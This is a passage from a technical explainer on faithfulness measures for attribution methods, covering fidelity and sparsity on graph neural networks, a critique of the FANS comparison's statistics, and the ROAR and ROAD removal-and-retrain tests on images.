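Suppose a classifier gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. The probability is 0.30 without the explanatory subgraph and 0.80 with the subgraph alone. In the probability form, Fidelity+ is 0.60 and Fidelity− is 0.10. In the accuracy form, they are 1 and 0, because the probability falls below 0.5 only when the subgraph is removed. As on images, accuracy is the coarser measure. If removing the subgraph had lowered the probability only to 0.55, Fidelity+ would have been 0 in the accuracy form despite a drop of 0.35.

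Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\right)$$

Here $|m_i|$ is the number of selected parts and $|M_i|$ the number of parts in the whole graph. An explanation that selects 6 of a molecule's 20 bonds has a sparsity of 0.7.

### Comparing explanations of equal size

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the explanation. A method that selects the entire graph gets a perfect Fidelity− of 0, since keeping the selection changes nothing. Its Fidelity+ is also likely to be high, since removing the selection leaves an empty graph. More generally, selecting more edges tends to raise Fidelity+, so a method could outscore a better one just by selecting more.

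Many methods output continuous scores, and the tester turns them into a selection by setting a threshold. The same threshold can select a tenth of the edges for one method and half for another. Yuan and colleagues therefore advise selecting the same percentage of the graph's parts for every method, or plotting fidelity against sparsity.

Comparing methods at equal percentages still has some difficulties. One of their datasets, built from sentences in film reviews, has graphs with about ten nodes on average, so adding one word to an explanation changes its sparsity by about 0.1. The percentage may also be far from the size of the pattern that matters. Amara and colleagues report that the known explanations cover about 22% of the edges in BA-2Motifs and 4% in MUTAG. At a sparsity of 0.7, an explanation contains 30% of the graph, so even a perfect method has to select mostly irrelevant edges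 in a MUTAG molecule. Some methods also score most edges at exactly zero. Once the tester has removed the edges with non-zero scores, the order of the rest is arbitrary, and Amara and colleagues recommend comparing methods before any of them reaches that point.

Yuan and colleagues compared seven methods with random selection on networks of the time. The results below are for a sparsity of 0.7. SubgraphX searches for a connected subgraph instead of scoring edges separately. BBBP is a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier.

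| Method | BA-2Motifs, Fidelity+ | BA-2Motifs, Fidelity− | BBBP, Fidelity+ | BBBP, Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.490 | 0.539 | 0.121 | 0.217 |
| SubgraphX | 0.864 | 0.069 | 0.452 | −0.017 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.497 | 0.534 | 0.106 | 0.165 |
| PGExplainer | 0.113 | 0.023 | 0.146 | 0.118 |

SubgraphX did best overall, and Yuan and colleagues recommended it as a comparison method for all future studies. Three of the four researchers had helped develop it. Most methods beat random selection, which the group took as evidence that the fidelity measures are correct, but it is only evidence that the measures can distinguish between methods.

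SubgraphX's Fidelity+ of 0.864 on BA-2Motifs is higher than a perfect explanation should reach. If the explanation selects exactly the house or the ring and the tester deletes it, only a randomly generated base graph remains, and the base graphs look alike in both classes. If the network gives these remainders an average probability $p$ of being house graphs, the former house graphs keep an average probability of $p$ for their original class and the former ring graphs keep $1 - p$. With equally many graphs in each class, the overall average is 0.5, so Fidelity+ cannot exceed 0.5. A higher score requires remainders that still differ between the classes and mislead the network about both, as when deleting one edge turns a house into a ring.

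### Differences between definitions

Papers that report "fidelity" do not always compute the same quantity. Amara and colleagues define it as an absolute difference and use the true label $y$ of the graph instead of the predicted one:

$$\text{fid} = \bigl|\,p(f(h(G)) = y) - p(f(G) = y)\,\bigr|$$

Here $h(G)$ is the explanatory subgraph, so this is a version of Fidelity−. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average of this quantity over the graphs, so higher is better.

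The choice of label matters when the network makes mistakes. Suppose a network sorts ten graphs into two classes and gets eight right. Removing the explanatory subgraphs makes three of those eight predictions wrong and one of the other two right. The predicted class changes for four graphs, so Fidelity+ is 0.4 by Yuan and colleagues' formula. Accuracy on the true labels falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which gives 0.2, because the corrected mistake cancels one of the new ones. Averaging the absolute change in correctness for each graph gives 0.4 again.

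The sign matters even when every prediction is correct. On graphs built from tweets, SubgraphX had a Fidelity− of −0.109, meaning that the network's confidence was higher on the explanatory subgraph than on the whole graph. This was the best result of any method under the signed definition, but an absolute difference would count it as an error of at least 0.109. The signed version suits a reader who wants the evidence for a prediction, since removing contradictory evidence should raise confidence, while the absolute version suits one who wants a subgraph that reproduces the network's output.

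### Redundant patterns and the combined score

Reporting two fidelities and a sparsity for every method makes it hard to name a winner. An earlier paper by Amara, Ying and others, *GraphFramEx* (2022), combines the fidelities into a single characterization score. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, use the version with equal weights, which is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

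$$\text{char} = \frac{2\cdot\text{Fidelity+}\cdot(1-\text{Fidelity−})}{\text{Fidelity+} + (1-\text{Fidelity−})}$$

For the molecule with fidelities of 0.60 and 0.10, the score is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72$. A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so an explanation has to be both necessary and sufficient to score well. The score lies between 0 and 1, as Guo and colleagues describe it, only when neither fidelity is negative, and either can be.

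Requiring both properties causes trouble when a graph contains redundant evidence, as in the molecule with two NO₂ groups. To put numbers on the problem, suppose a graph contains two copies of a motif, a small pattern of nodes and edges. The classifier outputs 0.9 if at least one copy is intact and 0.1 otherwise. Four possible explanations score as follows:

| Explanatory subgraph | Output after removal | Output when kept alone | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Combined score |
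|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both copies | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 |
| One edge from each copy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated edges | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

An explanation that contains only one copy is sufficient but not necessary. It would probably help a chemist who wants to know why the classifier flagged a molecule, yet it gets the same combined score as unrelated edges. Two isolated edges, from which the chemist would learn almost nothing, score 0.32 because deleting them happens to break both copies. The separate fidelities distinguish one copy from unrelated edges, which is a good reason to report them alongside any combined score.

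PGExplainer's results on BA-2Motifs resemble the first row. Its selections had the best Fidelity− of any method (0.023), but removing them changed the prediction far less than removing random edges. Evidently, the selected part and the rest of the graph were each enough for the network to predict the class. Each graph contains only one motif, so this redundancy must come from something other than a second motif, such as pieces of the pattern that remained after the removal.

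Amara and colleagues describe how accuracy may hold steady while a tester removes the first of several edges that carry the same information, then drop suddenly when the last one is removed. A tester who stops early would wrongly conclude that the edges don't matter. They retrain the network after each removal, but the same pattern can occur without retraining.

### Infidelity on graphs

The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues can be applied to graphs by deleting edges. The scores of the deleted edges should add up to the resulting drop in the network's output. Unlike fidelity, the measure needs no threshold for selecting a subgraph.

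Redundancy lowers the quality of even the best attribution here, but less drastically. In the example with two motifs, let the tester delete the first copy, the second copy or both, each equally often. The output falls by 0, 0 and 0.8. If the edges of each copy have scores that add up to $s$, the average squared error is

$$\frac{s^2 + s^2 + (2s - 0.8)^2}{3}.$$

This error is smallest at $s \approx 0.27$, where it equals about 0.07. The best attribution gives equal credit to both copies. Its error cannot reach 0 because a sum of separate scores cannot represent that either copy alone is enough. If the tester deleted only one copy at a time, the best scores would add up to 0 for each copy, so the attribution would show neither motif.

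### A benchmark from 2026

Researchers still use fidelity with current graph models. In May 2026, Guo and colleagues published a benchmark that compares twelve ways of learning from graphs, from simple embeddings to graph foundation models, which researchers pretrain on many graphs and then adapt to new ones. One of its five parts tests attributions for eight of the methods on eight node classification datasets, where the task is, for example, to predict the subject of a paper in a citation network. This part leaves out the other four methods because they have no suitable way to compute a gradient for each edge.

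The test has four steps for each node:

1. Take the subgraph within two edges of the node.
2. Score each edge by adding the sizes of the gradients at its two ends: $S_{(u,v)} = \|\partial z/\partial x_u\| + \|\partial z/\partial x_v\|$, where $z$ is the logit of the predicted class and $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$.
3. Remove the top 10% of edges and record the drop in the predicted probability, then keep only those edges and record the drop again.
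4. Compute the combined score, subtract the score for randomly chosen edges, and multiply by 100.

A result of 0 therefore means the gradient did no better than chance. GFT, a graph foundation model, had the highest mean at 31.30. GraphSAGE, a much simpler network trained separately on each dataset, came second at 27.23, and GIT, another foundation model, came third at 24.26. None of the other five exceeded 14.00.

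GFT's best result was on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles. Removing the top-ranked edges lowered the predicted probability by 58.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for random edges. Keeping only the top-ranked edges lowered it by 0.1 points, compared with 24.6 for random edges. The combined score was 66.8 for the top-ranked edges and 3.2 for random ones. Applying the formula to the average fidelities would give 74 for the top-ranked edges, which suggests that Guo and colleagues compute the score for each node and then average.

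The attribution method is the same throughout, so the ranking compares models. A model can score low because the gradient misses the edges it uses, or because it relies mainly on a node's own features and hardly uses the edges, in which case no attribution could score well. The benchmark's results therefore cannot show whether GFT is easier to explain than the GCN or just more dependent on a few edges.

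The edge score also depends only on the two nodes that an edge joins and contains no derivative with respect to the edge. Since a node's own features usually influence its prediction strongly, the edges attached to that node tend to rank high. If a node has five neighbours, each with nine further neighbours, the subgraph has 50 edges, and the top 10% could be exactly the five attached to the node. Deleting those five isolates the node, while five random edges would include one of them only about half the time. An attribution could therefore beat the random control by a wide margin without identifying which neighbours mattered. Drawing the random edges from those attached to the node would be a stricter control.

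On Tolokers, a network of crowdworkers in which the task is to predict who was banned, GFT scored 30.2 and GraphMAE, a model pretrained to reconstruct hidden features, scored 1.2. But in the benchmark's fairness tests, the two models had the same overall accuracy (78.16%) and the same accuracy on well-connected users (72.13%) and poorly connected ones (83.49%). This would happen if both models gave practically every user the same label. In that case, the edges that GFT's gradient highlights may affect its confidence in that label without explaining which users it considers likely to be banned. Fidelity based on accuracy would help to check this, but the benchmark bases it on probabilities.

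A score above zero doesn't guarantee that the highlighted edges supported the prediction. For BGRL, another pretrained model, removing the top-ranked edges on Tolokers raised the predicted probability by 4.1 points on average. The score was still 8.2, because removing random edges raised the probability even more.

The size of the explanation also affects the results. On Cora, a citation network, GFT's score rises from 20.3 to 40.5 when the explanation grows from 5% to 20% of the edges. On WikiCS, it falls from 63.7 at 10% to 55.7 at 50%.

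Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on molecules, deleting the top 20% of atoms along with their bonds and excluding those atoms from the pooling. The GCN had been among the weaker models on node classification, but it scored highest of the eight models on Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, with 59.9. On ChemHIV, where the task is to predict activity against HIV, the GCN scored 2.6 and BGRL scored highest with 33.9.

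## A published comparison on three image and three graph datasets

*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called FANS and compares it with 18 others on six datasets. The comparison includes removal tests on both images and graphs. FANS has the best score on almost every measure, but some of its leads are much firmer than others, and the image and graph tests have very little in common.

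### How FANS scores features

Many attribution methods alter one input feature and record how the output changes. Chen and colleagues point out that two features can produce no change for different reasons. Their example is a model with three features that outputs 1 if $x_1 - x_2 > 1$ and 0 otherwise. At the input $(1, 1, 1)$ the output is 0, and setting any combination of features to zero leaves it at 0. All three features therefore score 0, although the model uses the first two and ignores the third.

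FANS also uses similar inputs, such as $(1.2, 1, 1)$, where setting $x_2$ to zero raises the difference to 1.2 and changes the output. Setting $x_3$ to zero does not change the output for any input.

The method scores a subset of features by the probability that perturbing it is a necessary and sufficient cause of a change in the output. Let $A$ be the event that the tester perturbs the subset, and $B$ the event that the output changes by more than a small threshold $c$. In the opposite event $\bar A$, the tester perturbs all the other features instead. FANS combines two probabilities:

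- The probability of necessity (PN) covers cases in which perturbing the subset changed the output. It is the chance that the output would have stayed the same if the tester had perturbed the other features instead.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) covers cases in which perturbing the other features left the output unchanged. It is the chance that perturbing the subset would have changed it.

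The score weights each by how often its starting condition occurs:

$$\mathrm{PNS} = \mathrm{PN}\cdot P(A, B) + \mathrm{PS}\cdot P(\bar A, \bar B)$$

Suppose the tester perturbs the subset in half of the trials and the remaining features in the other half. Perturbing the subset changes the output 80% of the time, and perturbing the remaining features leaves it unchanged 90% of the time. The weights are 0.40 and 0.45. If the two results are independent, PN is 0.9 and PS is 0.8, so the score is $0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.72$. This is also $0.8 \times 0.9$, the probability that both results hold for the same input.

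To estimate PN and PS, FANS draws observed inputs that resemble the target and meet the starting condition, then applies the opposite perturbation to them and counts the outcomes. In each perturbation, every chosen feature has a one-half chance of being replaced. Trying every subset would take too long, so FANS uses gradient steps to adjust a mask of values between 0 and 1 to maximize the estimated PNS. The mask values become the attribution scores.

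### Two halves with different tests

| | Images | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10 | BACommunity, Citeseer, Pubmed |
| Task | One of ten classes for each image | One of eight, six or three classes for each node |
| Models | LeNet5 for the first two, ResNet18 for CIFAR10 | Three-layer graph convolutional networks |
| Test inputs | 4,000 random images per dataset | Number not stated |
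| Faithfulness measures | Infidelity, IROF | Fidelity+, Fidelity− |
| Replacement value for the attribution methods | Uniform random values between 0 and 1 | Zero |
| Other measures | Concentration, stability | Concentration, recall of the known motif (BACommunity only) |

LeNet5 is a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and ResNet18 is a deeper one with 18 layers. CIFAR10 contains 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs. Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks. BACommunity is a synthetic graph that joins two random graphs with house-shaped motifs attached, and a node's class depends on its position.

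Chen and colleagues write that they ran saliency, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients on both images and graphs, but they report guided backpropagation results only for graphs. Saliency and Integrated Gradients are the only older methods with results for both kinds of data, and no faithfulness measure is reported for both. Integrated Gradients has an IROF of 63.5 on CIFAR10 and a Fidelity+ of 0.52 on Citeseer. These scores come from different experiments, so they cannot show whether the method works better on images or on graphs.

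The ranking of the two methods is easier to compare across images and graphs. Integrated Gradients has a higher IROF than saliency on all three image datasets. On the graph datasets, it has a much higher Fidelity+ on Citeseer and ties with saliency on BACommunity and Pubmed. This is modest evidence that its advantage carries over from images to graphs.

Fidelity+ could have served as a common measure for the image and graph datasets. Its printed formula multiplies a general input vector by one minus the attribution scores and checks whether the predicted class changes, so it would work for pixels without modification.

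The metrics also use different replacement values on the image datasets. FANS gives each perturbed pixel a random value, so a black background pixel can turn grey. The formula for infidelity multiplies every pixel by a random number between 0 and 1, which dims the white strokes of a digit but leaves a black background black. IROF fills each removed segment with a colour. The paper does not specify this colour, although it made a large difference in Rieger and Hansen's own tests.

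### Results on images

The following table shows six of the eleven methods. IDGI is a variant of Integrated Gradients designed to remove noise from the gradients. Lower infidelity and higher IROF are better.

| Method | MNIST infidelity | MNIST IROF | Fashion-MNIST infidelity | Fashion-MNIST IROF | CIFAR10 infidelity | CIFAR10 IROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANS | 9.0×10² | 74.5 | 1.2×10⁴ | 63.1 | 1.7×10⁴ | 63.6 |
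| Integrated Gradients | 1.7×10³ | 73.3 | 1.7×10⁴ | 60.8 | 1.5×10⁵ | 63.5 |
| IDGI | 2.0×10³ | 64.7 | 2.6×10⁴ | 58.2 | 2.3×10⁴ | 19.5 |
| Saliency | 3.8×10⁴ | 64.3 | 1.8×10⁶ | 25.5 | 1.2×10⁸ | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 5.7×10⁵ | 69.2 | 2.8×10⁷ | 58.4 | 2.1×10⁸ | 51.4 |
| LIME | 6.6×10⁵ | 67.9 | 2.5×10⁸ | 28.6 | 1.1×10⁹ | 2.1 |

FANS leads in all six columns, and this consistency is stronger evidence than any single lead. The IROF margins are small, at 1.2 points on MNIST, 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR10, and Chen and colleagues report no error bars. With 4,000 images, a lead of 0.1 equals two standard errors if the per-image difference between the two methods' scores has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The actual standard deviation is probably larger, so the CIFAR10 result is best treated as a tie.

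LIME's score of 2.1 on CIFAR10 is harder to believe. It means that removing LIME's top segments one by one lowered the output by an average of only about 2% of its starting value. If the removal continued to the end, as in the original test, every method reached the same blank image, so LIME must have ranked the important segments almost last. A random order should do better. A wrong setting or a reversed sign could cause this, and a random ranking in the table, like the ones that Li and Ting and Guo and colleagues used, would have helped to detect such an error.

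Tuning may also have affected the results. Chen and colleagues searched for good settings for seven of the competing methods, but their list doesn't include LIME or occlusion. Both have settings that affect their performance, such as occlusion's patch size.

Infidelity ranges from 9.0×10² to 1.1×10⁹, a factor of more than a million. Because infidelity penalises attribution scores on the wrong scale, most of this range may reflect the size of the scores rather than how well they identify the pixels the network used. IDGI ranks second on CIFAR10 by infidelity but ninth of eleven by IROF.

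FANS's scores are mask weights between 0 and 1, and the method does not make them add up to the change in the output, so their scale affects the squared error. Suppose a digit has 100 white pixels, each with a weight of 0.6. If the pixels are dimmed by half on average, the predicted drop is $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 30$. If the output hardly changes, the squared error is about 900, however well the mask picks out the right pixels.

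A useful control would be a blank attribution that gives every pixel a score of 0. It always predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output. If the output is a probability, that average cannot exceed 1, and the blank attribution would beat every method in the table. It would lose to FANS on MNIST only if the output were a raw score that typically changes by more than 30.

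### Results on graphs

The graph table includes several methods designed for graphs. CFGNExplainer looks for a small set of edges whose removal flips the prediction. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan et al., 2022) introduced CF², which fits an edge mask using one loss for keeping the selected edges, another for removing them, and a penalty on the mask's size.

| Method | BACommunity Fidelity+ | BACommunity Fidelity− | BACommunity recall | Citeseer Fidelity+ | Citeseer Fidelity− | Pubmed Fidelity+ | Pubmed Fidelity− |
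|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANS | 0.7000 | 0.0000 | 0.5819 | 0.7600 | 0.0000 | 0.4251 | 0.0000 |
| Saliency | 0.6667 | 0.1000 | 0.5141 | 0.1800 | 0.0400 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.6667 | 0.1167 | 0.5204 | 0.5200 | 0.0400 | 0.0250 | 0.0000 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.4000 | 0.0667 | 0.4210 | 0.1821 | 0.0000 | 0.0750 | 0.0000 |
| PGExplainer | 0.4667 | 0.0500 | 0.6025 | 0.4292 | 0.2800 | 0.0258 | 0.0250 |
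| CFGNExplainer | 0.5167 | 0.1500 | 0.1987 | 0.5011 | 0.0000 | 0.3751 | 0.0000 |
| CF² | 0.4667 | 0.0667 | 0.6189 | 0.2200 | 0.0000 | 0.1250 | 0.0000 |

FANS has the highest Fidelity+ on all three graph datasets and is the only method with a perfect Fidelity− of 0 on all three, though GNNExplainer, CFGNExplainer and CF² also reach 0 on both citation networks.

A diffuse mask can preserve the prediction by keeping most of the graph, and Chen and colleagues do not compare selections of equal size. They measure sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when a single feature has all the weight. On Citeseer the index is 0.38 for GNNExplainer and 0.86 for FANS. GNNExplainer's result may therefore come from a diffuse mask, while FANS appears to preserve the prediction with much more concentrated scores.

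The methods rank differently when judged by recall of the house motif that defines the classes in BACommunity. Recall here is the share of the motif's edges that appear among a method's 12 highest-scoring edges. CF² leads with 0.6189, PGExplainer follows with 0.6025, and FANS is third. If each direction counts as a separate edge, the house has twelve edges instead of six, and CF² finds on average less than half an edge more than FANS. CFGNExplainer has a higher Fidelity+ than CF² but recovers only about a third as much of the motif. Evidently, a few edges outside the house can be enough to flip a prediction.

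### How many nodes were in the test

The Fidelity values for BACommunity suggest a test on 60 nodes. Each value is a share of the test nodes, so it must be a whole number divided by the number of nodes, and all the values for this dataset are multiples of 1/60. For example, 0.7000, 0.6667, 0.5167, 0.4667 and 0.4000 equal 42/60, 40/60, 31/60, 28/60 and 24/60. If so, FANS's lead in Fidelity+ over saliency and Integrated Gradients amounts to two nodes.

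For the number of test nodes, Chen and colleagues refer only to the configuration Wang, Wu and colleagues used in *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2021). That paper introduced a method called ReFine and tested it on four tasks that assign a label to a whole graph: molecules, scene descriptions, handwritten digits converted to graphs and a synthetic set of motifs. It used none of the three graphs in the FANS comparison, and none of its four classifiers is a graph convolutional network of the kind used in that comparison. The reference therefore does not show how many nodes the test covered.

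A difference of two nodes is too small to support a ranking. In the most favourable case for FANS, it flips the same 40 predictions as saliency and two more. If the methods were equally good, each of those two nodes would be equally likely to favour either method, so both would favour the same one half the time. The evidence for a difference in Fidelity− is stronger. Saliency fails on six nodes and FANS on none, and all six would favour the same method by chance about 3% of the time.

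Most values for Citeseer are multiples of 1/50 and most for Pubmed are close to multiples of 1/40, but some, such as 0.0607 and 0.1055, fit neither pattern, so the inferred sample sizes of 50 and 40 nodes are less certain here. If they are right, FANS leads by 12 nodes on Citeseer (38 against 26 for Integrated Gradients) and again by two nodes on Pubmed (17 against 15 for CFGNExplainer). The Citeseer lead is about 2.6 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples, which makes it the best-supported lead in Fidelity+. Chen and colleagues report relative improvements of 4.99%, 46.15% and 13.33% on the three graphs, but the two smaller improvements may each reflect a difference of only two nodes.

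Error bars would also have to cover differences between runs, because methods that learn a mask start from random values and can give different scores each time. Wang and colleagues report a spread for each method that learns, such as 0.955 ± 0.005 for ReFine and 0.895 ± 0.010 for GNNExplainer on molecules. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports 95% confidence intervals for NSEG, an earlier graph method from the group behind FANS. In that paper, PGExplainer's Fidelity− on one synthetic graph was 71.60% ± 15.97, an interval far wider than most of the gaps in the FANS table.

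Those intervals probably leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test nodes. CF² has a Fidelity+ of 99.25% ± 0.00 on the same graph, and the interval for a share below 100% would be wider than zero if it included that uncertainty. A complete comparison also needs error bars for the choice of test nodes.

### The overlap between the method and the measures

FANS's success on graphs is less surprising given that its objective is to find features that pass both fidelity tests on the same input. It also replaces graph features with zero, as the fidelity formulas do.

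The connection is even more direct in NSEG. The probability that two events both occur is at least the sum of their probabilities minus one. Applied to the share of inputs that pass both fidelity tests, this gives

$$\mathrm{PNS} \;\ge\; \text{Fidelity+} + (1 - \text{Fidelity−}) - 1 \;=\; \text{Fidelity+} - \text{Fidelity−}.$$

NSEG maximises a lower bound of this form, using probabilities in place of changed labels and adding penalties that keep the mask small and its values close to 0 or 1. A high fidelity score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but is weaker evidence that the selected edges would look important under a different test.

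Chen and colleagues ran an ablation on Citeseer and Pubmed, removing one component of FANS at a time:

- Without the sufficiency module, Fidelity− became much worse and Fidelity+ slightly worse. They explain that the selection then leaves out some of the features the prediction needs.
- Without the necessity module, Fidelity+ became much worse and Fidelity− hardly changed. The selection then contains redundant features, and the scores are less concentrated.
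- Without the resampling of similar inputs, both fidelities became worse.

Each module contains both experiments. The sufficiency module counts how often perturbing the subset changes the output, which resembles Fidelity+, but only for inputs on which perturbing the other features changed nothing, which resembles Fidelity−. The necessity module has the same two parts in the opposite order. The ablation shows that each module is mainly responsible for one of the two scores.

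This overlap does not fully explain FANS's results. CF² also optimises both removing and keeping, yet its Fidelity+ on Citeseer is only 0.22. FANS's definition of a change is also much looser than a change of label, with a threshold $c$ of about 0.0000004 for Pubmed. FANS leads on IROF, which its objective matches less closely, but those leads are small, and its largest well-supported lead is on a fidelity measure.

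The fidelity formulas also favor methods whose masks are already close to 0 or 1. As printed, they multiply the input by the scores without setting a threshold, so "removing" an edge with a score of 0.4 leaves it in the graph at 60% of its strength. On the synthetic graph Tree-Cycles, rounding the continuous masks at 0.5 lowered Fidelity+ from 100% to 21.61% for the version of NSEG that selects edges and node features together.

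### What a comparison across data types should report

A reader who wanted to repeat the FANS comparison would have to guess at several of its settings. The same gaps are easy to leave in any study that covers two kinds of data. A repeatable report would include the following:

- The trained models themselves, or their weights and accuracy, and whether the tester reads a raw score, a probability or a label.
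- The number of test inputs for each dataset, how the researchers chose them and whether they left out wrong predictions. On a single large graph, this means a list of the test nodes.
- The parts that the tester removes. For images, these may be pixels or segments, with the segmentation settings. For graphs, the report should separate edges from node features and deletion from a reduced weight.
- Two replacement values, one for computing the attribution and one for testing it, even if they are the same.
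- The rule that turns scores into a selection, and the size of the selection for every method.
- The exact formula and code for each measure. Chen and colleagues define their Gini index for scores sorted from largest to smallest. With four scores of which only one is above zero, that formula gives −0.75. Sorting from smallest to largest gives 0.75, and since their published values are positive, they presumably sorted that way.
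- The settings of every competing method, the search that produced them and the score that guided the search. The data for tuning should be separate from the test data.
- A random ranking that removes the same kind and number of parts. For infidelity, a blank attribution is a useful addition.
- The score for each test input, so that readers can compare methods on the same inputs, and a separate spread over repeated runs of each attribution method.
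- At least one faithfulness measure and several methods that appear in both halves. For example, the tester could remove the top 10% of pixels from each image and the top 10% of edges around each node, count the changed labels in both cases and subtract the result for a random selection.

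## Adjusting the model or the test to inputs with parts removed

A drop in a classifier's output during a removal test may come from lost information or from an out-of-distribution input, and the second effect can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 network that had classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. New networks trained from scratch on altered photographs reached 63.53% accuracy, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information. About 63 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost therefore came from its unfamiliarity with the alteration, and about 13 came from missing information.

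### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues' solution is called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It gives the network a chance to get used to the gaps before the test:

1. Train a network on the original images and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
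4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks at each level to average out chance differences.

An attribution method does well if the accuracy of the new networks falls quickly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds).

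Saliency, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, on every dataset and at every level. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, was no improvement. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each copy's scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores across the copies.

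The signs of the scores probably explain part of the poor result. Squaring the scores, without averaging any noisy copies, lifted the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring changes a ranking of single scores only if some of them are negative, so the basic versions presumably ranked pixels with strongly negative scores last. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps avoid this by using absolute values. The finding that gradients do worse than random is therefore best read as applying to signed gradients.

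Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

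### Testing a different network

ROAR's main weakness is that it computes attributions for one network but measures accuracy on another. For this reason, *GANMEX* (2020) treats the area over the perturbation curve as a measure of a particular model, and ROAR as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features.

Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. This is reasonable, but it does not work in reverse. Suppose the label is the sign of a signal $z$, and three features mix the signal with much stronger noise $\eta$:

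$$x_1 = \frac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad x_3 = \frac{z}{10} - \eta$$

A model that computes $x_1 - x_2 = z/10$ classifies every example correctly and ignores $x_3$. If $z$ and $\eta$ follow standard normal distributions and a tester replaces $x_2$ with its mean of zero, the model's accuracy falls to about 53%, which shows that it relied on $x_2$. But a model retrained without $x_2$ can compute $x_1 + x_3 = z/5$ and also classify every example correctly, so $x_2$ looks unimportant under ROAR.

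The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used have a similar structure. All 16 features contain the same noise in different amounts, so a linear model can use the 12 that are uninformative about the label on their own to cancel the noise in the other four. The early fall in accuracy without retraining, which they present as a failure of the ordinary test, therefore at least partly reflected the model's actual use of those 12 features.

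For models that explicitly select their features, Hooker and colleagues recommend masking the ignored inputs before retraining so that the new model cannot start using them. This would solve the three-feature example, because with $x_3$ masked, the retrained model would have only $x_1$ and would do no better than the original. For a deep network, though, nobody knows in advance which inputs it ignores.

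Redundant pixels can also delay the fall in accuracy until all of them are removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore test several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. The original ROAR study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Some of these datasets were for a reverse test that keeps the top-ranked pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) limits its ROAR experiment to the small images of CIFAR10 because of the computation required.

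### Information in the shape of the gaps

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. Suppose an attribution method outlines boats accurately. ROAR then turns every boat into a grey, boat-shaped patch, and a new network can learn that a patch of this shape means "boat". If it does, its accuracy stays high and the accurate attribution gets a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified this leakage of class information in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. It can be written in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X'$ be the altered image, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $Y$ the class. If the grey patches show exactly which pixels are missing, then

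$$I(X'; Y) = I(M; Y) + I(X'; Y \mid M).$$

The information a masked image carries about its class is the sum of the information in the shape of the gaps and the information the remaining pixels add once that shape is known. ROAR is meant to measure how much information the remaining pixels hold, but the accuracy of a retrained network depends on both terms.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills the gaps so that they blend into their surroundings and have less obvious outlines than grey patches. Its noisy linear imputation sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, then adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing, the tester solves for their values together. For example, suppose a row of four pixels has values 10, unknown, unknown and 40. If each unknown value must equal the average of the values on either side, the solution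 is 20 and 30.

ROAD does not require retraining, which eliminates most of the computation. Rong and colleagues also reported that the ranking of attribution methods depended less on whether the tester removed the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first.

Making the gaps less visible does not remove every effect of their shape, however. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised for a workshop in 2026, compared two ways of removing random pixels from CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither used the network at all, yet accuracy after retraining was very different:

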